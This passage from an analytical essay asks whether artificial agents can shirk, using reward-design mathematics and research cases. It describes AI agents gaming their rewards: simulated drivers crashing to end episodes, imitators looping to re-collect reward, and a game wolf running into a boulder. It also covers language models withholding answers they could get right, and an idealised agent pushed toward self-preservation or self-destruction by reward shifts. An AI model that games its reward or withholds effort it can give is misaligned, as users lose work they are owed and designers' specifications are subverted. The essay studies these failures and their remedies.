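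Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat the amount of mental control as something the brain chooses. Control here means keeping attention and behaviour on a goal when habit or distraction pulls elsewhere. In a simplified form of their theory, the value of applying control at intensity *u* is

*EVC*(*u*) = *P*(*u*) · *R* − *cost*(*u*),

where *P*(*u*) is the chance of success at that intensity, *R* is the reward for succeeding, and *cost*(*u*) rises with intensity. The brain estimates this value for the options open to it and applies the intensity with the highest. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

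| Control | Chance of success | Cost | Value if *R* = 10 | Value if *R* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 29 |
| High | 0.9 | 6 | 3 | 30 |

With a reward of 10, medium control is best, because the better work that high control would produce isn't worth the extra effort. With a reward of 40, high control is best. The theory also predicts that people will ease off when trying harder makes little difference. If the chances of success under low, medium and high control were 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the values for a reward of 10 would be 4, 2.5 and 0, and low control would be best. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* tested this in two studies and found that people performed best when they expected a larger reward and expected it to depend more on their effort.

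An agent that follows this rule can meet all four conditions for shirking. If its employer requires high control and pays 10, the agent will supply medium control, though it would supply more for 40. The equation doesn't specify where the cost comes from. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists four possible sources, drawn from the literature and its own proposal: energy, lost opportunities, the limited number of processing units, and the gradual weakening of those units with use. Energy and weakening are most naturally understood as bodily costs, but lost opportunities and limited processing units affect any system with limited capacity and more than one thing to do.

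### How fast to work

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, calculated exactly how much reward an animal loses by taking longer to act. They modelled a rat in a box with a lever that delivers food. The rat chooses what to do next and how quickly to do it. Acting fast takes more energy, and acting slowly delays everything else the rat could be earning. Niv and colleagues call the loss from this delay "the cost of sloth".

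Let *t* be the time the rat takes over an action. The cost of haste is *C*/*t*, where *C* is a constant that sets how expensive speed is. Let *r* be the average reward the rat earns per unit of time, after costs. An action that lasts *t* gives up *r* · *t*, because the rat could on average have earned that much in the meantime. The total cost that depends on speed is

*C*/*t* + *r* · *t*.

When *t* is small the first term is large, and when *t* is large the second is. The total is lowest where a slight change in *t* makes no difference to it, which is where its derivative is zero:

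−*C*/*t*² + *r* = 0, so *t* = √(*C*/*r*).

If *C* is 4 and *r* is 1, the best delay is 2, and the total cost is 2 + 2 = 4. A delay of 1 or 4 would bring the total to 5. If *r* falls to 0.25, the best delay doubles to 4, and the total cost is 2, compared with 2.5 at the old delay of 2. The rat's muscles and the effort needed for speed haven't changed, but it works half as fast because its time is worth less.

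The reward for pressing the lever helps determine *r*, though it does not appear in the formula directly. Suppose the rat does nothing but press, and each press brings a reward of *U*. Its net reward per unit of time is (*U* − *C*/*t*)/*t*, which is highest when *t* = 2*C*/*U*. If *C* is 4, a reward of 4 per press gives a delay of 2 and an average reward of 1. In this simple case, halving the reward per press to 2 halves the speed of work, giving a delay of 4 and an average reward of 0.25.

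The model explains why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming, which brings no food. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so *r* is higher and the rat gives up more reward with every second it spends on anything. It therefore does better to finish grooming quickly and get back to the lever.

Niv and colleagues also proposed that the brain represents *r* by its background level of dopamine. They simulated a loss of dopamine by reducing *r* to 40% of its true value, which by the formula makes the best delay about 1.6 times as long. The evidence for the proposal is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment in which people responded faster when the average reward was higher, and this link was stronger in those who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently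 of Opportunity Cost* (2016) found that dopamine's effect on vigor in healthy volunteers did not depend on opportunity cost, so dopamine may change the speed of action by some other route. The derivation does not depend on dopamine's role, because it holds for any agent with a cost of haste and limited time.

If haste carried no penalty (*C* = 0), the best delay would be zero, so opportunity cost alone only makes an agent hurry. In the rat, *C* comes from the energy that fast movement takes, but haste can also cause mistakes. Suppose *t* is the time an agent spends checking each piece of work, and *C*/*t* is the expected loss from errors it misses. The same formula gives the best checking time, and the agent checks less when its time is worth more. If *C* is 4 and *r* rises from 1 to 4, the checking time falls from 2 to 1 and the expected loss from errors doubles. An agent whose instructions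 called for a checking time of 2 would then be shirking, though nothing in the calculation depends on muscle or fuel.

### Motivation and a body that can fail

A defender of the biological view could accept all of this mathematics but object that it takes reward for granted. Food is rewarding because an animal dies without it, whereas a program's reward is just a number that the designer has declared good. On this view, a program has no reason of its own to work, and therefore no reason to avoid work.

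Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, make the bodily account of reward precise. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to the levels it needs. Each quantity is one dimension of a space, in which the body's current condition is one point and its ideal condition is another. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, they define drive as the distance between the two points. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces this distance.

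Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 short of food. If its drive is the straight-line distance from its ideal point, the drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal that makes up the missing food reduces the drive to 3, so the meal has a reward of 2. If the animal is already at its ideal point, the same meal takes it 4 units past and has a reward of −4. Work lowers reward in this scheme because it uses up food and water. An animal with everything it needs therefore does best to rest, unless it expects to need something later. This is true even without a separate penalty for effort.

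From these definitions, Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. The proof explains why the same food can be attractive before lunch and repellent afterward. It cannot show that all reward works this way, because it defines primary rewards as outcomes that meet physiological needs. The storeroom cart in section 1 learned from a reward of +1 per box, with no ideal number of boxes and no condition to keep stable.

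In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that ordinary robots lack anything like feeling because nothing that happens to them matters to their own survival. Drawing on homeostasis, they proposed building robots from soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors that register the damage and a need to regulate their own condition. In their view, this need would give a robot something at stake when it acted, even without living tissue.

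However, a programmer can write the need into the software. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* does this by treating processes inside the body as part of the environment that an artificial agent learns to manage, and by rewarding the agent for keeping its internal state in balance. Such an agent can learn to eat when its simulated stores are low and leave food alone when they are full, even though the hardware running it needs no food.

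Two agents with the same rule for choosing will stop work at the same point, whether the quantity they protect is a real battery or a number labelled "battery". Man and Damasio could object that a simulated shortage is not a real one, since the programmer can refill the simulated battery by typing a number. That is a fair point about whether the agent *cares*, but it does not help to explain behaviour. On this view, real vulnerability is a condition for genuine motivation, which shirking as section 1 defined it does not require.

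### What a network has in place of fatigue

An artificial neural network computes its output using weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the network is the same after a thousand answers as after one. The chips may heat up and slow down, but this only delays the answer. A language model may do worse late in a long conversation, when it has much more text to take into account. This can look like tiredness, but starting a new conversation fixes it immediately, without any rest.

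Every fragment of text that a language model produces takes electricity and time on an expensive chip, so a long answer costs the operator more than a short one. This cost doesn't affect what the model learns unless the developer subtracts something for it from the reward, for example through a penalty on length. The deduction then works like the cart's trip penalty in section 1.

Opportunity cost has a closer counterpart. An agent may have ten documents to check and a limit on how much text it can write, so the more it writes about the first document, the less it can write about the other nine. If its reward depends on the total number of errors it finds, training will favour leaving a document once the next one is likely to yield more errors per line written. This helps the total, but the agent may do less on the first document than its instructions required and less than it could have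 done. The limit leads to this behaviour only if training rewards using it well or the agent has learned to do so elsewhere.

Delay can also lead a program to skip work, even when it has no limit on its work and no penalty for doing it. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a future reward by a discount factor, a number below 1, for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that takes five steps is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 at the start. An agent offered 6 for stopping now will take it and leave the longer job undone. With a factor of 0.99, the longer job is worth 9.5, so the agent does it.

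## When stopping or doing nothing earns the most reward

An agent may take an exit that pays well, but it may also leave for nothing if carrying on would cost more than the job pays. Suppose a job takes *T* steps, each step costs *c*, and finishing brings a prize *G* with probability *p*. On average, working is worth

*pG* − *cT*.

An agent that maximises reward should leave whenever exiting gives more reward than the job's expected *pG* − *cT*. If exiting gives a reward of *x*, the job is worth doing only when *p* is greater than (*x* + *cT*)/*G*.

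An agent is guaranteed a reward of 1 if it completes a job of ten steps, each with a penalty of 0.2. The penalties total 2, so finishing yields a net reward of −1, and the agent does better by leaving at once without penalty. It would succeed if it tried, so inability doesn't explain why it leaves. If someone else did the first six steps, the remaining penalties would total only 0.8, and the same agent should finish the job for a net reward of 0.2.

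### Quitting partway

The formula undervalues work when the agent can quit partway through. Suppose the prize is 5, the chance of success is 0.3, and each of the ten steps still subtracts 0.2 from the reward. An agent that had to commit to all ten steps would expect 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and should not start. But if the first two steps reveal whether the job can succeed, the agent can take those two steps, losing 0.4, and continue only if it can. Continuing then earns 5 − 1.6 = 3.4, so the whole plan is worth 0.3 × 3.4 − 0.4 = 0.62. The best policy is to start every job and abandon an average of seven out of ten after two steps, which an observer could easily mistake for a lack of persistence.

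*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for when a language model that reasons at length before answering should give up. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and giving up earns a fixed amount in between. The best policy is to give up whenever the expected value of continuing falls below that amount. With these scores, the value of continuing is the chance of ending with a right answer, which the researchers trained a small network to estimate from the language model's internal activity. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the rule stopped it on nine attempts in ten, 64% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 34% under simpler rules.

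The estimate assumes that the model will finish each answer, so it leaves out the benefit of being able to quit later. Davidov and colleagues call this benefit the "option value of waiting". Their proofs allow for cases where a rule that waits does better than theirs because an answer that starts badly can recover.

### Adding a constant to every step

Designers often add a small constant to the reward at every step, to make an agent hurry or to keep it going. This is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. Let *R* be the total reward of an episode and *T* its length. Adding *b* to every step changes the total to *R* + *bT*, so the difference between two episodes becomes

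(*R*₁ − *R*₂) + *b*(*T*₁ − *T*₂).

If the episodes are the same length, the second term is zero and the better episode is still better by the same amount. If their lengths differ, a positive *b* favours the longer episode and a negative *b* favours the shorter one.

The table applies this to the ten-step job with a prize of 1. The agent can quit at once, finish the job, or wander for 100 steps until time runs out.

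| *b* | Reward per step | Quit at once | Finish in 10 steps | Wander for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 | −20 |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The job, the prize and the agent's abilities are the same in every row, but the best policy changes from quitting to finishing to wandering. Finishing is best only if *b* is between 0.1 and about 0.21.

The constant makes this difference because an agent that quits receives no further reward, so quitting at once is worth 0 whatever *b* is. If the agent kept receiving *b* for every step it skipped, all episodes would in effect have the same length and the constant would cancel out.

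A bonus for progress is safer if the agent loses the same amount when it slips back. The designer gives each situation a score and, at each step, adds the change in score to the reward. Over an episode these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so going round in circles gains nothing. If every ending has the same score, the bonus cannot favour one ending over another. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) builds on this result.

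### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Designers can introduce a shift of this kind into the reward without meaning to. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's actions from an expert's, and the agent earns more reward the more its actions resemble the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that common formulas for this reward are biased towards long or short episodes. Let *D* be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. The formula −log(1 − *D*) is never negative, so it favours staying in the episode, however poor the imitation, while log *D* is never positive, so it favours ending the episode early.

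They illustrated the problem with an expert that moves from one position to a second and then to a goal. An imitator could step back from the second position to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. Stepping back earns almost nothing, because the expert never did it, but the imitator then collects the reward for the opening move a second time. With the always-positive formula and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 1.06 by their figures, and the expert's direct route earns 0.77.

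Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every action. A simulated one-legged robot trained with it still scored about a third as much as the expert, because each step before it fell earned the same positive reward. The same reward formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. To remedy this, they also learned a reward for the time after an episode ends, so that ending was no longer worth 0 by default.

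Designers still have to deal with this problem. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers to imitate recorded traffic. A vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, which makes the average reward negative, and they report that this often drives agents to "terminate as fast as possible", that is, to crash. The recorded drivers almost never crashed, so the agents cannot have copied this from them.

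The team had previously added a constant of 5 to the reward at every step. But as the discriminator became more accurate, it gave lower rewards, so agents had less reason to stay on the road. The team then adjusted the constant throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. On one set of traffic recordings, this cut the collision rate from 1.38% with their earlier driving model to 0.70%. Setting the level too high made the driving safer but less like the recordings.

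Roboticists use the same remedy. The walking robot in *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) earns a reward for survival, partly to keep it from trying to end episodes early at the start of training. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a constant bonus at each step serves the same purpose. But according to *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), agents with positive rewards may never complete a task that ends on success, because finishing would stop the rewards. The paper's solution is to shift the rewards until all of them are negative.

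### An idealised agent that seeks its own end

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to an extreme case, the death of an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. A dead agent collects no further reward, so death has a value of 0.

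If rewards are never negative and some other action leads to a positive total, the agent will avoid any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action as soon as one is available, because death gives a total of 0 and every alternative gives less. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, although it still ranks rewards in the same order. Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might use this as a safeguard, building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but added that a suicidal agent would be a risk in its own right.

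*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example of this effect. One action earns 1 and is safe. The other earns 2, but half the time it ends the run before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has a weight of one half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent should take the risk.

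Wyeth and Hutter also question part of the 2016 argument. The idealised agent's predictions can leave some probability unassigned, so the chances of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues treated the missing probability as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this and suggest that it may only reflect what the agent cannot predict. If an agent with only negative rewards cautiously assumed the worst about what it couldn't predict, it would expect the unknown to bring the lowest reward indefinitely and would have no reason to seek it out. Wyeth and Hutter do not think ignorance by itself justifies this much pessimism, but the possibility shows that the 2016 result depends on an ending being worth 0. An ending is worth 0 in the driving simulator because the program stops counting reward when a vehicle crashes.

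### When silence is the best answer

A language model can leave a question unanswered, which is a small exit of its own. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −*w*, and silence 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *w*)*p* − *w*,

which is greater than 0 only if

*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

With *w* = 3, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. At a chance of 0.7, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so silence is better. With *w* = 1, the penalty used in *TIAR* (2026), the threshold is 0.5. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit the rule to Chow (1970).

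Most popular tests of language models have no such penalty, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this rewards confident guessing. It proposes stating a threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for *w*. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted marks for wrong answers.

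*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold its prompt stated. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions left unanswered rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% the highest threshold called for. By these averages, the model answered roughly 55% of all questions correctly at the lowest threshold and 41% at the highest, so at the highest it left blank some questions it could have answered correctly.

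An earlier method had failed to produce this effect, and its models were about equally willing to answer whatever the threshold. The reward was right, but He and colleagues traced the failure to the training procedure, which rescaled rewards within each group of attempts. This usually cancelled the size of the penalty, so most of the difference between thresholds never reached the model.

A small change in reward can also sharply change how often a model answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, and trained separate models with different rewards for declining to answer. When declining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, they should have declined only questions they had less than a 5% chance of getting right, yet the share they answered dropped sharply. Raising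 the reward further made little difference. This may be because the models had almost no chance of answering many of the questions correctly. But Che and colleagues found that models trained with a penalty for errors could also stop answering questions they were still able to solve.

Whether silence is shirking depends on the assignment. A model told to answer every question does less than its instructions require if it skips those it would probably get right. The model that He and colleagues trained was following its instructions when it stayed silent, even on questions it could have answered, so it was not shirking.

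### A monitor that ends failing runs

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately built quitting into a system. StopLoss is a small language model that monitors a coding agent and ends its run when failure looks likely. The coding agent itself does not change or learn to quit. The researchers trained the monitor on excerpts from thousands of finished runs, labelled by whether the run eventually passed its tests. The monitor first checks a run after five steps, then every three steps, reading only the step count and the last three actions with their results. The team tested it by replaying complete runs, so they knew how each stopped run would have ended.

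Ending runs early saves money on those that would fail, but it also loses some that would succeed. Let *g* be the share of the running cost that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of the monitor as a share of the running cost, and *r* the share of successful runs that it stops by mistake. The cost per solved task is multiplied by

(1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*),

which is a saving only if *g* > *m* + *r*.

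When the coding agent GPT-5.6 Luna worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, StopLoss stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. With the same agent on the more expensive SWE-bench Pro, it cut the cost by 24.2% but stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Claude Opus 5, used as a monitor, was better at predicting which runs of another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, would fail on Verified, and stopping them avoided 16% of the running cost. But its checks cost 45% as much as the runs, so each solved task cost about a third more overall.

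The 40 lost successes on SWE-bench Pro are an acceptable trade under the break-even rule, because the rule treats one solved task as a replacement for another. Someone who needed one of those 40 tasks done might not accept that trade. Still, StopLoss is quitting by design, not shirking, because the coding agent did not hold back effort and the monitor did the job its operators gave it.

### Whether the fault is the designer's

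A natural objection is that none of this is shirking, because the designer made the mistakes. An agent that leaves a job worth −1 has chosen correctly, and so has the storeroom cart in section 1 that learned to stay still. Correcting the reward fixes the behaviour without changing how the agent learns or chooses. On this view, an agent fails only if it falls short of its own goal, and these agents achieve theirs.

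People did not choose how burdensome they find effort either, because evolution set that. People still blame a night guard who skips half the rounds, even though natural selection made walking tiring. If a burden imposed from outside ruled out shirking, people could not shirk either.

The reply is right about where the penalties for effort come from, but the comparison is inexact. Evolution made effort unpleasant for the guard, but an employer assigned the rounds. The cart's designer both assigned the deliveries and set the penalty for each trip, much like an employer who fines a guard for every completed round, and most people would blame that employer. The comparison works better when one party sets the reward and another assigns the task, as when a company trains a language model and a customer gives it work. The customer had no say in the model's reward, just as the guard's employer had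 no say in human evolution.

A bad reward can arise without a designer writing it. In the driving simulator, the agent was penalised for staying on the road because the discriminator became good at recognising simulated driving. The designers did not decide to punish driving, though they bear some responsibility because they chose the method and could correct its effects.

Some of these examples are also weak evidence of shirking because the agent may have been unable to do the task. A simulated driver that crashes early in training has probably not yet learned to drive. The ten-step job avoids this problem by assuming that success is certain, but it is a calculation, not an observation of a trained agent.

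The objection blames the designer, but whether shirking needs a body is a question about causes. If the reward fully explains why an agent quits, the explanation doesn't involve living tissue or bodily need. Anyone who blames the designer therefore concedes that quitting can have a non-biological cause. The objection would be much weaker against an agent that quit even though its reward favoured working.

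## When work would pay but the agent learns to avoid it

A standard example is a simulated car that learns to sit at the bottom of a valley, although its reward would be far higher if it drove out.

### A car that stays in the valley

In the continuous version of Mountain Car, a long-established test problem, a car starts between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must roll back and forth, climbing higher with each swing. At every step, the program chooses a force *a* between −1 (full power to the left) and 1 (full power to the right). According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, each step subtracts 0.1*a*² from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. The episode ends after 999 steps if the car hasn't reached the goal.

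Under this reward, reaching the goal always scores higher than staying still. A car that used full power for all 999 steps would lose 999 × 0.1 = 99.9, so it would score 0.1 if it arrived on the last step, while a car that never moved would score 0. A car that arrived after 100 steps at full power would score 90, or just over 30 with a discount factor of 0.99.

A learner that has never reached the goal has never received the 100-point reward. Suppose it starts by choosing forces at random, evenly across the range. The average of *a*² is then 1/3, and it loses about 33 points over a full episode. If it halves every force, it loses about 8, and if it stops pushing, it loses nothing. Pushing less raises the score but also makes the car less likely to reach the goal by accident. The task's original page, the Gym wiki's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that doesn't find the target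 soon enough "will figure out that it is better not to move".

*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured how often this happened with DDPG, a widely used learning algorithm at the time. DDPG needs some random variation to discover anything new. It reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22% of 1,000 trials when the car's actions were randomly varied, and in 42% when the network's weights were varied instead. In the same study, a method that ignored the reward and simply collected varied behaviour reached the goal after about 3,800 steps on average. It often succeeded in its opening phase, when the car was driving more or less at random, so the task was fairly easy for a program that ignored the reward.

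Later work found simple remedies. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of random force, one drawn afresh at every step and one that changed gradually. Untrained cars scored about −30 with either. After training, the cars with gradually changing forces solved the task and the others failed, probably because a push has to last to build up a swing. The penalty for effort was the same in both cases, so it cannot alone explain why only some of the cars learned to avoid it.

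Another remedy is to make the agent seek information. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) tested such an agent on a modified version of the task, in which the episode continues after the car reaches the goal. The agent reached the goal in every run, after a median of 284 steps. Without the drive to seek information, it reached the goal in the first episode in 5 of 10 runs, while its model of the world was still random, and never after the second episode. *Optimal Initialization of Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a different remedy, comparing widely different ways of driving instead of improving one in small steps.

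The idle car is still a doubtful case of shirking, and I would call it ignorance instead. The engine is strong enough, but the program has never learned to swing the car up the hill, so the case lacks the evidence of ability before retraining that section 1 requires. It does show that a program can learn to avoid effort with no body to protect, no human behaviour to copy, and a reward that favours the work.

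### Robots that would rather stand

A similar problem arises when engineers train robots to walk. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a four-legged robot in simulation, with penalties for the force and speed of its joints. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties were low and stood still when they were high. Standing still was a local optimum, meaning that it scored better than any slightly different behaviour. A beginner's clumsy steps incur the penalties and make little progress, so the robot's score would have had to fall before it could learn to walk well.

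To solve this, the team started the penalties at 30% of full strength. After each round of training, they raised the current fraction to the power 0.997, which brings it to 41% after 100 rounds and 94% after 1,000. The robot learned to walk while the penalties were weak and kept walking as they approached full strength. The finished controller broke that robot's speed record by 25%.

Under the same final reward, a robot can therefore keep walking or keep standing still, depending on what it learned first. The designers are responsible for the order of training, but to explain why a robot stands still, we have to consider its history as well as its reward.

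Researchers still phase in penalties gradually. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises all of its penalties from zero during training, partly so that their exact sizes matter less. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) instead adds a bonus of 0.02 for every step in which its two-legged robot moves forward fast enough, because the robot loses 0.5 for a collision and could avoid that penalty by standing still.

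### The wolf and the boulder

A wolf in a computer game became famous in China for giving up. According to ChinAI's 2021 newsletter issue *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock, and −0.1 for every second before a catch. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into a boulder, which ended its game.

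To see why this could happen, assume that an unsuccessful chase lasts 20 seconds and so costs 2. If the wolf catches a sheep with probability *p*, and we ignore the time a successful chase takes, chasing is worth

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 2.

Crashing scores −1, so it beats chasing when *p* is below 1/12, or about 8%. This is the quitting threshold from section 4, except that here the chance of success depends on practice. A beginner that catches a sheep 5% of the time averages −1.4 by chasing, so it does better to crash. A skilled wolf that succeeds 60% of the time averages 5.2, but a wolf that always crashes gets no practice and remains a beginner.

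One of the game's designers, known as Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and the wolf learned to catch sheep with more of it. It presumably still chased sheep occasionally, which would have let it improve. This makes the wolf a poor symbol of permanent surrender, although many Chinese readers took it as one. Some compared it to young workers who "lie flat", or opt out of overwork, because promotion seems out of reach.

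### One bad first try

Bad luck can also teach a learner to avoid work it can already do. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) explored how learning could produce the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to traits such as risk aversion. They named the result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

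The effect occurs because a learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner will keep choosing an option it overrates and find out that it is worse than expected, but will avoid an option it underrates and get no further evidence about it.

Suppose a job yields an average reward of 0.5, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while doing nothing yields 0. The job is worth doing. But if a learner works only until the average of its own results falls below 0, it has a 31% chance of getting a negative result on its first try and stopping for good. Other learners stop later, after a few bad early results. In the long run, about 47% of such learners abandon the job.

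The opposite mistake, staying in a bad job, doesn't last. If the job's average reward is −0.5, 31% of learners will get a positive result on their first try and continue, but their averages will all eventually fall below 0 and they will leave. A large group of these learners would therefore come to avoid every bad job and almost half of the good ones. They would look lazy or timid, although none of them finds work unpleasant.

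Patience reduces the problem: a learner that always tries the job ten times before judging it has a 6% chance of rejecting the good job, though it loses 5 on average while testing the bad one. Denrell also extends the theory to learners that try a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. These learners still collect less evidence about the options they underrate.

The hot stove effect is closer to shirking than the idle car is, because the learner has already done the job and is still just as able to do it. If someone had assigned the learner the job, it would meet all four conditions, since changing how it learns would get it back to work.

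### Evidence that changes nothing

More evidence doesn't always help, because a learner may be unable to use it. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) describes a task in which a program starts at one end of a line and earns the reward by taking even a tiny step to the left. Movement carries no penalty. Yet in about 1% of 10,000 runs, the program learned to go right at every step and never recovered. Random variation still took it left occasionally, so its training data contained rewards. When the researchers replaced the programs' behaviour with perfect examples after 20,000 steps, those that were already stuck still didn't recover.

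DDPG trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses the action. To improve the actor, training checks whether the critic's estimate would rise if the chosen action changed very slightly. In the failed runs, the critic gave a high value to steps that led directly to the reward and zero to all others. If the actor always moved right as far as it could, a slightly shorter step also had a value of zero, so training did not change the actor.

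The actor tended to drift to one extreme before it had received any reward. Training always succeeded when the program found the reward within its first 50 steps, but only 87% of the time when it took more than 1,600. Going right involves as much movement as going left, so these failures are not laziness, but they show that a learner can keep receiving evidence that an action is rewarded and still not take it.

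### Silence on questions a model can answer

A penalty for wrong answers can stop a language model from answering questions it could get right (section 4). Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −3 and silence 0. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right when it answers. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% of them right. Answering then averages 0.8 on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.4 per question overall, compared with −0.7 for answering everything.

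Training should teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. But the quickest way to improve on −0.7 is to answer less often in general, and because the same network handles both kinds, the model also answers fewer easy questions. The average score then rises towards 0, which looks like progress even though the model is missing points it could earn on the easy questions.

Che and colleagues proved that such a model can get stuck. In their analysis, the reward's effect on the internal number that controls *p*, the model's probability of answering, is multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.008 when *p* is 0.008, so a model that has almost stopped answering learns very little from the few answers it still gives. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull a silent model back towards answering,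 but the same factor shrinks that pull too.

They confirmed this on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, using 500 questions that it usually got right. Within ten training updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

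I find this the most convincing case of shirking so far. The researchers measured the model's ability while it was silent, and it would have scored higher by answering the easy questions. Human habits don't explain the silence, because the control model learned from the same human writing and kept answering.

But the researchers set up the conditions for failure. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing in the first word of each response. The silence also isn't always permanent. In a single run with a larger model, it lasted about 6,000 updates before the median returned to 1.0, though the mean reached only 0.65.

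Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence separately. The operator can then withhold low-confidence answers once the model is in use. Since the model can no longer choose silence during training, training cannot teach it to do so.

### Learned helplessness

Psychologists have studied a similar kind of giving up in animals since the 1960s. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the accidental finding that started this research. Dogs that had received 64 unavoidable shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different box, although they only had to jump over a low barrier.

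Martin Seligman and Steven Maier then separated the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. One group of dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one from the first and received the same shocks, but could not end them. A third group received no shocks. Only the second group later failed to learn to escape shocks. In a further experiment, first giving dogs shocks they could end protected them against the effect of inescapable ones.

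Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. An action makes a difference if it changes the chance of relief. If that chance is 0.8 when the animal acts and 0.3 when it does not, acting adds 0.5. If the chance is 0.3 either way, acting adds nothing, and even a little effort is a reason to stay still. Any learner that can keep count of outcomes could reach the same conclusion, with or without a nervous system.

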